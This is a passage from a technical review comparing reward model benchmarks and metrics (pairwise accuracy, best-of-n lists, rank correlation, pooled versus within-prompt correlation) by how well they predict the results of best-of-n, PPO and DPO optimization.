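RewardMATH changed both the style of the solutions and the number of them, so its results don't show which change mattered more. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, separated the two by comparing 16 benchmark designs on the same 14 reward models. For each reward model they ran best-of-n selection with up to 1,024 samples and measured overoptimization as the area between the curves for the reward model's score and for true accuracy, divided by the area under the accuracy curve. They then calculated how much of the variation in this measure each design's scores could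 account for (r², which runs from 0 to 1). These are the results for one of their two policies:

| Correct solution | Incorrect solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| Written by a person | 1 from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
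| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 style variants of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

Most of the improvement came while the test still used pairs. Rewriting the correct solution and varying the source of the incorrect one raised r² from 0.03 to 0.82, and increasing the number of incorrect solutions from one to nine added another 0.12. Three incorrect solutions that differed only in style did far worse than a single one from a random model. The pattern was similar for the other policy. With only 14 reward models and one subject, the smaller differences in the table may be noise, but the experiment gives little support for the idea that a longer list helps regardless of which responses it contains.

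### RMB

RMB, published in the same month as RewardMATH, covers general conversation. It has about 3,200 prompts from real users in 49 scenarios, 37 testing helpfulness and 12 testing harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues collected responses from 14 language models and had GPT-4 grade each one on a five-point scale. They used the same graded responses to build more than 18,000 pairs and a set of lists, where each list has one winner and several losers.

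Researchers who favor lists of responses argue mainly that a reward model's job in training is to reward high-quality responses, and that pairwise comparisons don't test this directly. Lists also resemble best-of-n selection. In the researchers' own tests, list scores generally tracked best-of-five results better than pairwise scores did.

The 19 models tested scored about 18 points lower on lists than on pairs, and their list scores varied more. On the harmlessness prompts, for example, the reward model ArmoRM and the chatbot Gemini 1.5 Pro had almost the same pairwise accuracy, 66.3% and 66.1%, but scored 49.7% and 29.9% on lists. Some of that gap may not reflect how well the models judge responses, because chatbots sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material under their safety policies.

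### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one correct response and three incorrect ones. About 70% are human-written prompts that no earlier benchmark had used, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Malik and colleagues wanted new prompts because many benchmarks reuse questions from the tests that developers later run on the finished policy. A reward model's score might then appear to predict the policy's results only because the two tests share questions. They checked their prompts against 20 common tests and found no overlap.

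The responses come from 20 language models, with some written by people. Using many models matters because reward models slightly favour the writing of the language model they were built from. The method of producing wrong responses differs across the six domains:

- **Factuality (475 prompts).** Some wrong responses contain natural mistakes, and others come from models told to insert subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled the responses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked the labels. The team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed.
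- **Precise instruction following (160).** Each prompt includes a rule such as "Answer without the letter u", and a program checks whether each response obeys it. All four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so that they are similar in general quality.
- **Math (183).** The team took the majority answer from several models as correct, then checked every item by hand.
- **Safety (450).** The correct response declines a request that the others comply with. The team left out categories where people disagree about what a model should do.
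- **Focus (495).** The wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt, so they read well but miss the question.
- **Ties (102).** These prompts have several correct answers.

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as one Focus prompt. The instruction-following score is also noisier. With 160 prompts and a score near 66%, its standard error is 3.7 points, so a gap of a few points between two models could easily be chance.

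The highest score Malik and colleagues report is 84.1%, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The model belongs to a family of reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, and *Human-AI Curation Synergy* reports that the family achieved the best results on seven benchmarks. The model scored 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety, so those domains are close to saturation despite a chance level of 25%. Its 66.3% on precise instruction following leaves much more room for improvement.

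The lower chance level widens the usable range from 50 points to 75. Scores in the two formats can be compared by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the range. The best RewardBench score in 2024, 89.0%, becomes 78%, and the best RewardBench 2 score, 84.1%, becomes 79%. (The second figure is approximate because Ties has its own scoring rule.) After adjusting for guessing, the best model on RewardBench 2 does about as well as the best model did on RewardBench in 2024.

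Choosing one of four responses only partly resembles best-of-n selection. In practice, all the responses come from one policy, n is often 16 or more, and several or none may be correct. Mixing responses from different models may not matter much, at least for factuality. Malik and colleagues built versions of the factuality domain with all four responses from one model and with responses from different models, and reward models' scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. The fixed ratio of one correct response to three wrong ones is harder to justify as an imitation of best-of-n selection, since a policy that is right 90% of the time will rarely produce it.

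### How much of the fall in scores is arithmetic?

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and they describe the new benchmark as much harder. Scores would fall even if each comparison were as easy as before, because a reward model now has to get three comparisons right to pass a prompt, instead of one.

Let p be the share of these comparisons that the reward model gets right, averaged over the three wrong responses and all prompts. Every prompt it passes has three correct comparisons, so best-of-4 accuracy can't be higher than p. Every prompt it fails has at least one error, so the share of failed prompts can't be more than 3(1 − p). Therefore

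1 − 3(1 − p) ≤ best-of-4 accuracy ≤ p.

Pairwise accuracy doesn't determine how often a reward model ranks the correct response first among several. Suppose a model has 90% pairwise accuracy on 100 prompts, each with one correct response and three incorrect ones. Comparing the correct response with each incorrect one gives 300 comparisons, and the model gets 30 wrong. If the errors fall on 30 different prompts, it ranks the correct response first on 70 prompts. If they fall three to a prompt, it does so on 90. If errors were independent, it would do so on about 73.

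The gap between the two bounds is 2(1 − p), or twice the pairwise error rate. The format alone can therefore explain a 20-point fall only if the model scores 90% or less on pairs. A model that scores 95% could lose at most 10 points this way, and any further loss would have to come from harder comparisons.

Malik and colleagues give both scores for 17 reward models that they trained. On average these fell from 76.8% to 56.6%, which matches the reported 20 points. The table shows five of them, with the range that the format alone would allow:

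| RewardBench | Range allowed by the format | If errors were independent | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89.3% | 67.9–89.3% | 71.2% | 69.5% |
| 88.9% | 66.7–88.9% | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| 83.7% | 51.1–83.7% | 58.6% | 68.5% |
| 78.5% | 35.5–78.5% | 48.4% | 60.0% |
| 67.9% | 3.7–67.9% | 31.3% | 41.4% |

All 17 scores on RewardBench 2 lie inside the range. If errors were independent, the format would have cut the average to about 50%, which is below the actual average. Errors tend to cluster, so the format's true effect is probably smaller. Still, RMB's scores fell by about 18 points when only the format changed and the responses came from the same graded pool. Most of the 20-point fall for these 17 models may therefore well be an arithmetic effect of the format. The calculation is rough because the two benchmarks cover different domains and weight them differently.

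The ranking of these models barely changed either. Their scores on the two benchmarks have a Pearson correlation of 0.97, although the group includes some models deliberately trained on reversed preferences, which raises the correlation. Malik and colleagues found a weaker correlation among reward models from other developers. They suspect some of those models had been tuned to do well on the original RewardBench. New prompts would expose such tuning even if the benchmark had kept using pairs.

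RewardMATH is a clearer case of harder data. With nine wrong solutions, the lower bound becomes 1 − 9(1 − p), so a model that kept 95% pairwise accuracy would pass at least 55% of problems. A model that scores 30% must get less than 93% of the individual comparisons right, so the format can't account for the whole fall from 95% to 30%.

### RMGAP

Like RewardBench 2, RMGAP uses four responses per list, but none of RMGAP's is wrong in itself. Zhou and Li had seven language models write four responses to each of 1,097 prompts in clearly different styles, which varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, the short, formal response goes with a request for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one goes with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety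 workshop.

This design removes the shortcut that spoiled RewardBench's maths pairs, because each response is the right choice for one prompt and a wrong choice for the other three. A reward model that ignored the prompt and always preferred the response with some fixed trait, such as the greatest length, would get exactly 50% of pairs and 25% of lists right, the same as guessing.

Two paraphrases of every prompt make a third metric possible. Ranking consistency is the share of cases in which a reward model puts the four responses in the same order for all three wordings. It separates models that look identical on accuracy:

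| | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |

Among the 24 model configurations tested, an ordinary reward model had the highest pairwise score, and a general language model used as a judge had the highest best-of-4 score. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either, but the judge changes its ranking after a harmless rewording in five out of six cases.

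Consistency isn't useful without accuracy, though, since a reward model that always preferred the longest response would be 100% consistent. Two models trained with DPO were 56% and 59% consistent, about the same as the best reward model, but picked the right response only 30% and 31% of the time. Zhou and Li did not test whether any of the three metrics predicts the results of training a policy.

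### The case for keeping pairs

Lambert and colleagues note that people labeling preferences most often see two responses at a time. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, also choose between two, so the human-preference part of PPE consists of pairs. To build a list of responses with one right answer, a designer needs either a task where correctness can be checked or a judge who can grade every response. Malik and colleagues used checkable tasks and left out subjective preferences.

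The second option makes labelling errors add up. GPT-4's labels in RMB agreed with human annotators on 75.4% of sampled helpfulness pairs. If agreement is the same on the comparisons within lists, the bounds from the previous section imply that people would agree that the winner beats every loser in 51 to 75% of lists with two losers, and in 26 to 75% of lists with three. A reward model that matched human judgment perfectly could therefore fail a large share of these lists.

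Long lists are also hard for language-model judges to rank. Four responses have 24 possible orders, and 32 have about 10³⁵. Even with four responses, a small Qwen model in RMGAP that ranked them all at once gave the same order for all three paraphrases only 1.6% of the time. Comparing 32 responses two at a time would take 496 judgments per prompt. Zhou and colleagues left such judges out of their best-of-five experiments because the judges would have needed too much AI feedback.

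Grading each response separately takes only 32 judgments, but it can produce ties. On RewardMATH, most language models outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero because they gave correct and incorrect solutions the same mark. Malik and colleagues give half a point for a two-way tie at the top and a quarter for a four-way tie. They also test each judge with both grading and direct choice, and report the better result. Under these rules, judges do well with four responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% on RewardBench 2, among the top five models.

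A benchmark can make pairs harder without adding responses. RM-Bench, another 2024 benchmark, takes a correct and an incorrect response from the same model and writes each in three styles, from concise to detailed with formatting. It averages accuracy over all nine pairings, including those where the incorrect response has the more attractive style. The 17 reward models that averaged 76.8% on RewardBench averaged 64.2% on RM-Bench, where chance is also 50%.

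A designer who has collected several responses to a prompt can use both formats, since one correct response and three wrong ones also make three pairs. Collecting several responses per prompt may also be a good use of labelling effort, as Wen and colleagues found that adding responses was more effective than adding prompts on a fixed budget.

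## Which metric predicted optimization best in direct comparisons?

No metric clearly beat pairwise accuracy in the two studies that tested many metrics against the same optimization results. Wen and colleagues used best-of-n selection and PPO, with reward models as the gold standard, and found that almost every metric computed from the order of five responses predicted the outcome about equally well. Frick and colleagues trained nine policies with DPO and had people vote on the results. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor. Both studies used models from 2024, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

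In their 2025 study of maths benchmarks, Kim and colleagues found that, on some test designs, a stricter metric better predicted the results of best-of-n selection, while pairwise accuracy better predicted the results of PPO.

### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models, each starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on more than 100,000 public preference pairs. For each model, they flipped a different share of the labels, swapping the chosen and rejected responses. They arranged the flips so that the share of pairs labeled differently in any two training sets exactly equaled the difference between their flipped shares. For example, the sets with 10% and 25% of labels flipped differed on 15% of the pairs.

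Each of the ten then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as imperfect reward models, which gives 90 combinations. Wen and colleagues optimized Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each of the ten, once by best-of-n selection with n = 1,280 (about 6.2 nats by the formula) and once by PPO with no KL penalty. They used the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench. A reward model's accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs on which it preferred the same response as the gold model.

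They measured regret with a ratio of two gains in gold score:

ratio = (gold score after optimizing against the reward model − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimizing against the gold model − starting gold score).

The ratio is 1 when the reward model works as well as the gold model, and 0 when optimization produces no gain. Dividing by the achievable gain makes results comparable across gold models with different score scales.

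### How well did accuracy predict regret?

More accurate reward models generally led to better policies, and the relationship was stronger for best-of-n selection than for PPO:

| Agreement between accuracy and policy results | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

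Ignoring ties, the Kendall correlations mean that the more accurate of two reward models also led to the better policy about 83% of the time for best-of-n selection and 73% of the time for PPO. Mean reciprocal rank measures how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate of the nine reward models. It would be 1 if that model always led to the best policy, and about 0.31 for a random pick.

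Reward models with nearly the same accuracy could still have very different regrets. The gold score also hardly fell as n grew when the gold model was trained without flipped labels, but it fell for nearly every reward model when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped, even at similar accuracies. Random, normally distributed error would not produce such a fall.

The PPO correlations also aren't stable to two decimal places. In a separate test of the KL penalty, the same ten reward models gave a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with no penalty, compared with 0.61 in the main experiment. Wen and colleagues don't explain the gap. In the separate test, the correlation rose to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and was 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. They think a moderate penalty makes PPO's results more predictable by keeping it closer to the starting policy. But mean reciprocal rank fell from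 0.52 with no penalty to 0.38 at 0.1, so the most accurate reward model was less likely to give the best policy. They attribute this to the penalty limiting how far any policy can improve, which gives chance more influence on which one ranks first.

Besides flipping labels, Wen and colleagues built one set of reward models from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another by training on between one tenth and all of the data. They tested both sets with best-of-n selection. Accuracy predicted regret much less well in the set trained on different amounts of data, possibly because those reward models were so similar to one another.

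### Five responses instead of two

Wen and colleagues then collected five responses per prompt and computed ten metrics. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the regret ratio. NDCG, a metric from search engine research, gives most weight to the top of the ranking.

| Metric | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
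| Pairwise accuracy, all ten pairs | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| Best-of-5 recovery rate | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.650 ± 0.018 | 0.675 ± 0.022 |
| NDCG | 0.655 ± 0.032 | 0.658 ± 0.039 |
| ξ coefficient | 0.677 ± 0.026 | 0.688 ± 0.026 |
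| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

Best-of-5 recovery predicted the results of best-of-n selection only slightly better than pairwise accuracy on the same five responses, by 0.010, even though it imitates that method. For PPO, pairwise accuracy was ahead by 0.001. ECE was the only metric that did badly, probably because it measures how well a reward model's confidence matches its accuracy, not how well it ranks responses.

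The Kendall row shows that such small differences mean little. Without ties, Kendall correlation should rank reward models exactly as accuracy over all ten pairs does. Ties were rare in this experiment, but the two rows differ by 0.009 and 0.015, about the size of best-of-5's advantage for best-of-n selection.

Using all ten pairs instead of one raised the correlation by 0.021 for best-of-n selection and 0.029 for PPO. Both gains are smaller than the ± figures for a single pair. Consistency improved more clearly, with the ± figure for best-of-n selection dropping from 0.039 to 0.015, so a developer with only one test set would be less likely to get a misleading result by chance.

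The ± figures come from repeating the calculation on 64 test sets with freshly sampled responses. The ten reward models stayed the same, so the figures don't show how much the results would change with a different ten. The 90 combinations share those ten reward models, so they provide much less information than 90 independent tests would.

The experiment may also have made the metrics look more alike than they are. Random label flips probably worsen a reward model in every respect at once, so accuracy, correlation and best-of-5 recovery all fall together. Such flips are unlikely to produce a reward model that orders most responses well but scores the worst one highest. That model would do well on some metrics and badly on others, and this experiment hardly tests which metrics would then predict optimization best.

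### Extra responses or extra prompts?

Testing five responses per prompt requires collecting more responses than testing two, so Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the total number of responses fixed. The advantage of adding responses per prompt over adding prompts shrank as the test set grew, and enlarging the test set beyond about 5,500 responses helped little.

Wen and colleagues found that, with a fixed labelling budget, extra responses per prompt no longer gave a significant advantage in predicting PPO results. They measured the budget in pairwise comparisons and ranked the responses with a sorting algorithm that used noisy labels. Sorting five responses takes about seven comparisons, so the same budget covers far fewer prompts than it would with single pairs. Extra responses still helped to predict best-of-n results, but on a small budget the benefit faded quickly as the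 number of responses rose.

### Which responses and prompts were most informative?

The choice of responses had a larger effect than most choices of metric. RewardBench's original pairs, one per prompt, gave a correlation of 0.753 for best-of-n selection, higher than any metric in the five-response table. For PPO they gave 0.610, lower than every metric in that table except ECE. Wen and colleagues also built test sets from the responses of one language model at a time:

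| Source of the responses | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Llama-3-8B (the policy itself) | 0.644 | 0.648 |

Test sets made of the policy's own responses gave the best predictions for PPO and the worst for best-of-n selection. The ± figures are around 0.04, so much of this ordering could be chance. Wen and colleagues conclude that a test set doesn't need responses from the policy the developer plans to optimize.

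They found a clearer pattern in the quality of the responses. They ranked many responses to each prompt by gold score, divided them into groups by rank, and built test sets of pairs with the better response from one group and the worse response from another. The most informative pairs combined a middle-ranked response with a low-ranked one for best-of-n selection, and a high-ranked response with a middle-ranked one for PPO.

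Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes harder than best-of-n selection, so the policy produces mostly high-ranked responses and the reward model has to tell good ones from average ones. They did not test this explanation separately. It is plausible for PPO but less convincing for best-of-n, since choosing one response from 1,280 is also strong selection and should depend on the top of the ranking. Still, for benchmark designers, the result suggests that accuracy on pairs of one good and one terrible response may be a poor predictor of how well a reward model works with PPO.

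The choice of test prompts also mattered, but differently for the two methods. With best-of-n selection, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on maths prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on each of the other categories, so a developer who cares about maths should test on maths prompts. With PPO, accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of only 0.15 with maths results, while accuracy on safety prompts had a correlation of 0.31. Wen and colleagues think that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO because a single policy learns from all of them.

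In another experiment, GPT-4o reworded some of the test prompts without changing their meaning. This had little effect on how well accuracy predicted best-of-n results, but its Spearman correlation with PPO results fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts rose.

### Nine policies and 12,190 human votes

Frick and colleagues used human votes instead of a gold model. They selected nine popular general-purpose reward models, ranging from 7 to 340 billion parameters, that scored well on RewardBench. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all of them. The highest-scoring response to each prompt became the chosen one. The rejected response came from a randomly drawn position in the ranking, which was the same for every reward model.

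DPO on these pairs produced nine policies that differed only in the reward model used in their training. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing responses from these policies and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which model had written which response. The Arena score summarises each model's wins and losses using the Bradley-Terry model.

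The table shows the nine results alongside three of the metrics from PPE, Frick and colleagues' benchmark. The model-ranking column gives the Spearman correlation between the reward model's ranking of 20 language models and people's ranking of them.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human preferences | Model-ranking correlation | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
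| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 |

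The starting policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, so it would win only about 56% of votes against it. Each score has a 95% interval of roughly ±10 points, so the order of the bottom four is uncertain.

Frick and colleagues report that pairwise accuracy on human preferences had the highest correlation with Arena scores, at 0.77. Metrics based on correctness were less predictive. Their published averages allow a rough comparison of individual metrics:

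| Metric | Pearson correlation with Arena score |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy on human preferences | 0.71 |
| AUC on correctness | 0.63 |
| Pairwise accuracy on correctness | 0.60 |
| Best-of-k curve: maximum | 0.53 |
| Best-of-k curve: loss (sign reversed) | 0.49 |
| Best-of-k curve: end score | 0.45 |
| Model-ranking correlation | −0.05 |

(The 0.71 uses accuracy over the whole human-preference dataset, which may be why it is lower than the reported 0.77.)

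About half of pairwise accuracy's lead over the best-of-k measures comes from the data, because human preferences predicted human votes better than correctness did. On the correctness data alone, pairwise accuracy still led the three best-of-k measures by 0.07 to 0.15.

One weakness of human preference pairs is that people often prefer longer responses. A baseline that scores responses by length agreed with people on 59.8% of the pairs. OffsetBias-8B had lower agreement, yet it led to the fourth-best policy. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for length and formatting, the correlations for human-preference metrics fell slightly, while those for correctness metrics did not change.

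A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted optimization slightly better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues standardised each reward model's accuracy in six categories, such as coding and hard prompts, and used a value near the bottom of the six. Using this value raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category during training, so a reward model needs to be accurate in all of them.

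RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores. In 2025, Malik and colleagues, some of whom had built RewardBench, wrote that progress on reward model benchmarks had not led to similar progress in downstream tasks.

### How much can nine reward models show?

With nine reward models and roughly normal data, the 95% interval is about 0.22 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.77, and about −0.11 to 0.90 for a correlation of 0.60. These intervals overlap heavily, so the experiment can't establish that one metric is better than the other. The thousands of votes make each policy's score more precise, but each correlation is still computed from only nine reward models.

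Much of the result depends on one reward model, Athene-RM-70B, which has the highest Arena score and leads both accuracy columns. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.55 for human-preference accuracy and from 0.60 to 0.33 for accuracy on correctness pairs.

Frick and colleagues also looked at 12 metrics in 12 domains. With so many correlations, the metric with the highest one will usually do less well on new reward models. The increase from 0.77 to 0.80 may also be overstated, because they tried many ways of combining the categories on the same nine reward models.

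Similar reward models also produce lower correlations. Suppose a metric has a correlation of r with policy results in a varied group of reward models. In a group where the metric's standard deviation is only a fraction u of what it was, the correlation becomes

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

if the relationship is a straight line with the same amount of scatter throughout. With r = 0.9 and u = 1/3, the correlation drops to 0.57, although the metric is just as informative about any given difference between two reward models.

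This matters most for RewardBench, because Frick and colleagues chose reward models that already did well on it. A narrow range of scores can bring a positive correlation close to zero, but not below it. With nine reward models, chance can then easily make the correlation negative. If some developers had tuned their models to RewardBench, the correlation would fall further.

Wen and colleagues used a range of open reward models for best-of-32 selection and had GPT-4o grade the selected responses on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores generally did better, though results varied considerably among models with similar scores. The negative correlation in PPE is therefore good evidence that RewardBench couldn't separate the best reward models of late 2024, but only weak evidence that its scores were misleading in general.

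### Why did rank correlation do well in one study and badly in the other?

Spearman correlation was as good as accuracy at predicting regret in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but it had almost no relationship with Arena scores in PPE. Wen and colleagues computed it over five responses to one prompt, while the PPE figure compares rankings of 20 language models.

Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 language models better than any of the other eight reward models, with a correlation of 0.95, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, 56.6%. Averaging scores over thousands of responses hid most of its individual errors. DPO uses the scores of individual responses, so the errors remained in the training data, and the resulting policy ranked near the bottom.

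In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the web page for their PPE benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest using accuracy to test reward models for training, and Spearman correlation to test judges that rank language models. PPE provides no evidence about rank correlation within a prompt, so it doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' result.

The optimization methods differed as well. In the PPE experiment, each reward model scored only a fixed set of responses from the starting policy, and none from the policy being trained. Under PPO, the policy keeps producing new responses and can drift towards ones that the reward model overrates. Frick and colleagues note that the maximum, loss and end score of the best-of-k curve may matter more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization. Their experiment gives little reason to drop those measures when testing a reward model for PPO or for best-of-n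 selection with a large n.

### A third comparison, in maths

Kim and colleagues' comparison of 16 benchmark designs reports results for optimized policies as well as the overoptimization measure. They ran best-of-64 selection on 500 maths problems with 14 reward models and two policies, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. PPO needed more compute and was harder to combine with some of the reward models, so they ran it with ten reward models for the Mistral policy and nine for the Llama policy.

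The reward models varied much more than those in PPE. With the Mistral policy, the best led to correct answers on 56.2% of problems and the worst on 26.2%. The worst, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant, had scored 95.1% on RewardBench's maths pairs, 15 points more than the best. When GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions in those pairs step by step, the OpenAssistant model's score fell to 20.2%. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of length bias.

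Two of the designs make it possible to compare metrics on identical responses. One sets a single correct solution against nine incorrect ones, and the other sets three correct solutions against three incorrect ones. Both involve nine comparisons per problem. A strict score counts a problem only if the reward model gets all nine comparisons right, which in the one-against-nine design is best-of-10 accuracy. An average score is simply pairwise accuracy over the nine comparisons. Kim and colleagues publish every reward model's scores and results, which give these values of r²:

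| Policy and method | Reward models | 1 against 9, strict | 1 against 9, average | 3 against 3, strict | 3 against 3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, best-of-64 | 14 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Llama, best-of-64 | 14 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Mistral, PPO | 10 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama, PPO | 9 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

In the one-against-nine design, best-of-10 accuracy and pairwise accuracy predicted optimization almost equally well for both methods. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' five-response table, even though the reward models here were real ones from many developers. With nine comparisons per problem, it seems to matter little whether the evaluator averages them or requires all nine to be right.

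The metrics differed a little in the three-against-three design. With both policies, the strict score predicted best-of-n results better, while the average predicted PPO results better. Kim and colleagues argue that PPO needs a stable learning signal more than a perfect ranking. They may be right, but the PPO evidence is weak, because all the PPO policies finished between 25.2% and 30.2% correct and a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points.

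For PPO, the choice of responses again mattered more than the choice of metric. Using three correct solutions instead of one raised r² for the average score from 0.70 to 0.83 with the Mistral policy and from 0.69 to 0.82 with Llama. Part of the gain may come from variety, because the single correct solution was always a human solution rewritten by GPT-4o, while the three came from a range of models.

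Based on these results, Kim and colleagues recommend using their overoptimization measure to check a benchmark, but not as the goal of its design. Of the 16 designs, the strict three-against-three score correlated most strongly with this measure, with an r² of 0.94 for the Mistral policy. The average score had a lower r², 0.89, but predicted the PPO results better. They measured overoptimization only under best-of-n selection, so a design chosen to match the measure may be too specialised for PPO.

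Kim and colleagues also tested the average three-against-three score outside maths, using nine reward models and best-of-16 selection with the Llama policy. On coding problems, it predicted results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench. On safety prompts, its Spearman correlation with the results was above 0.6, but r² was not statistically significant. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results. Kim and colleagues say the safety results were unstable because the test had only 200 prompts and a language model decided whether each response was a refusal.

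## Can a reward model correlate well with gold scores and still choose badly?

It can, if the correlation mixes responses to different prompts. Suppose a language model acting as a judge scores two responses to each of two prompts:

| | Gold score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt X, response 1 | 9 | 8.4 |
| Prompt X, response 2 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Prompt Y, response 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Prompt Y, response 2 | 2 | 2.6 |

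The pooled Pearson correlation, computed over all four responses, is 0.98. Yet the judge scores the worse response higher on both prompts, so the correlation within each prompt is −1, and best-of-2 selection would do worse than a random pick. The pooled correlation is high only because the judge scores both responses to X above both responses to Y, which doesn't help a user who wants the better answer to X.

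Pooled correlation can also make a good reward model look bad. A reward model that scored the same four responses 2, 1, 8 and 7 would choose correctly both times, but its pooled correlation would be −0.95. Bradley-Terry training wouldn't correct those scores, because its loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt.

### The two parts of a pooled correlation

Every score is the sum of its prompt's average and the response's deviation from that average. The pooled correlation splits in the same way:

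pooled r = r_between × √(B_judge × B_gold) + r_within × √(W_judge × W_gold).

B is the share of a score's variance that comes from differences between prompt averages, and W is the remaining share. r_between is the correlation between the judge's prompt averages and the gold ones, and r_within is the correlation between their scores' deviations from those averages. In the example, the between-prompt term is 0.986 and the within-prompt term is −0.005. Swapping the judge's two scores on each prompt would make both of its choices right, but would raise the pooled correlation only from 0.98 to 0.99.

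An evaluator can also compute a correlation for each prompt and average the results, but this gives every prompt the same weight. Suppose a judge correctly ranks two responses with gold scores of 9 and 1 on one prompt, but misranks two with gold scores of 5.1 and 5.0 on another. The average of the two correlations is 0, whereas r_within can be above 0.99 because the misranked responses are almost equally good. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) recommends correlating the differences between scores for the same source text when testing automatic translation metrics. With equal numbers of responses per prompt, this gives the same value as r_within. A single extreme score can distort it.

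Two of the 26 translation metrics they compared don't use the translation. One scores only the source text and the other only a reference translation, so each gives the same score to every system's translation of a passage. Both metrics have zero correlation within passages, but they ranked 13th and 15th on pooled correlation, ahead of the widely used metric BLEU. They could do this because some passages are harder to translate than others, and the metrics predicted that difficulty.

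### A test on 5,000 prompts

Landesberg measured the gap for best-of-n selection in March 2026, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four responses: two from Llama 3.3 70B, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response out of 100. The gold scores were reference ratings supplied with the data.

The pooled correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Choosing the response with the highest mark recovered 21.0% of the gain of perfect selection over a random pick. GPT-5 picked the best response on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

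Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's marks and 81% of the variance in the gold scores. So by the formula, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47 pooled correlation. A judge that cannot tell apart responses to the same prompt could still have a pooled correlation of 0.41.

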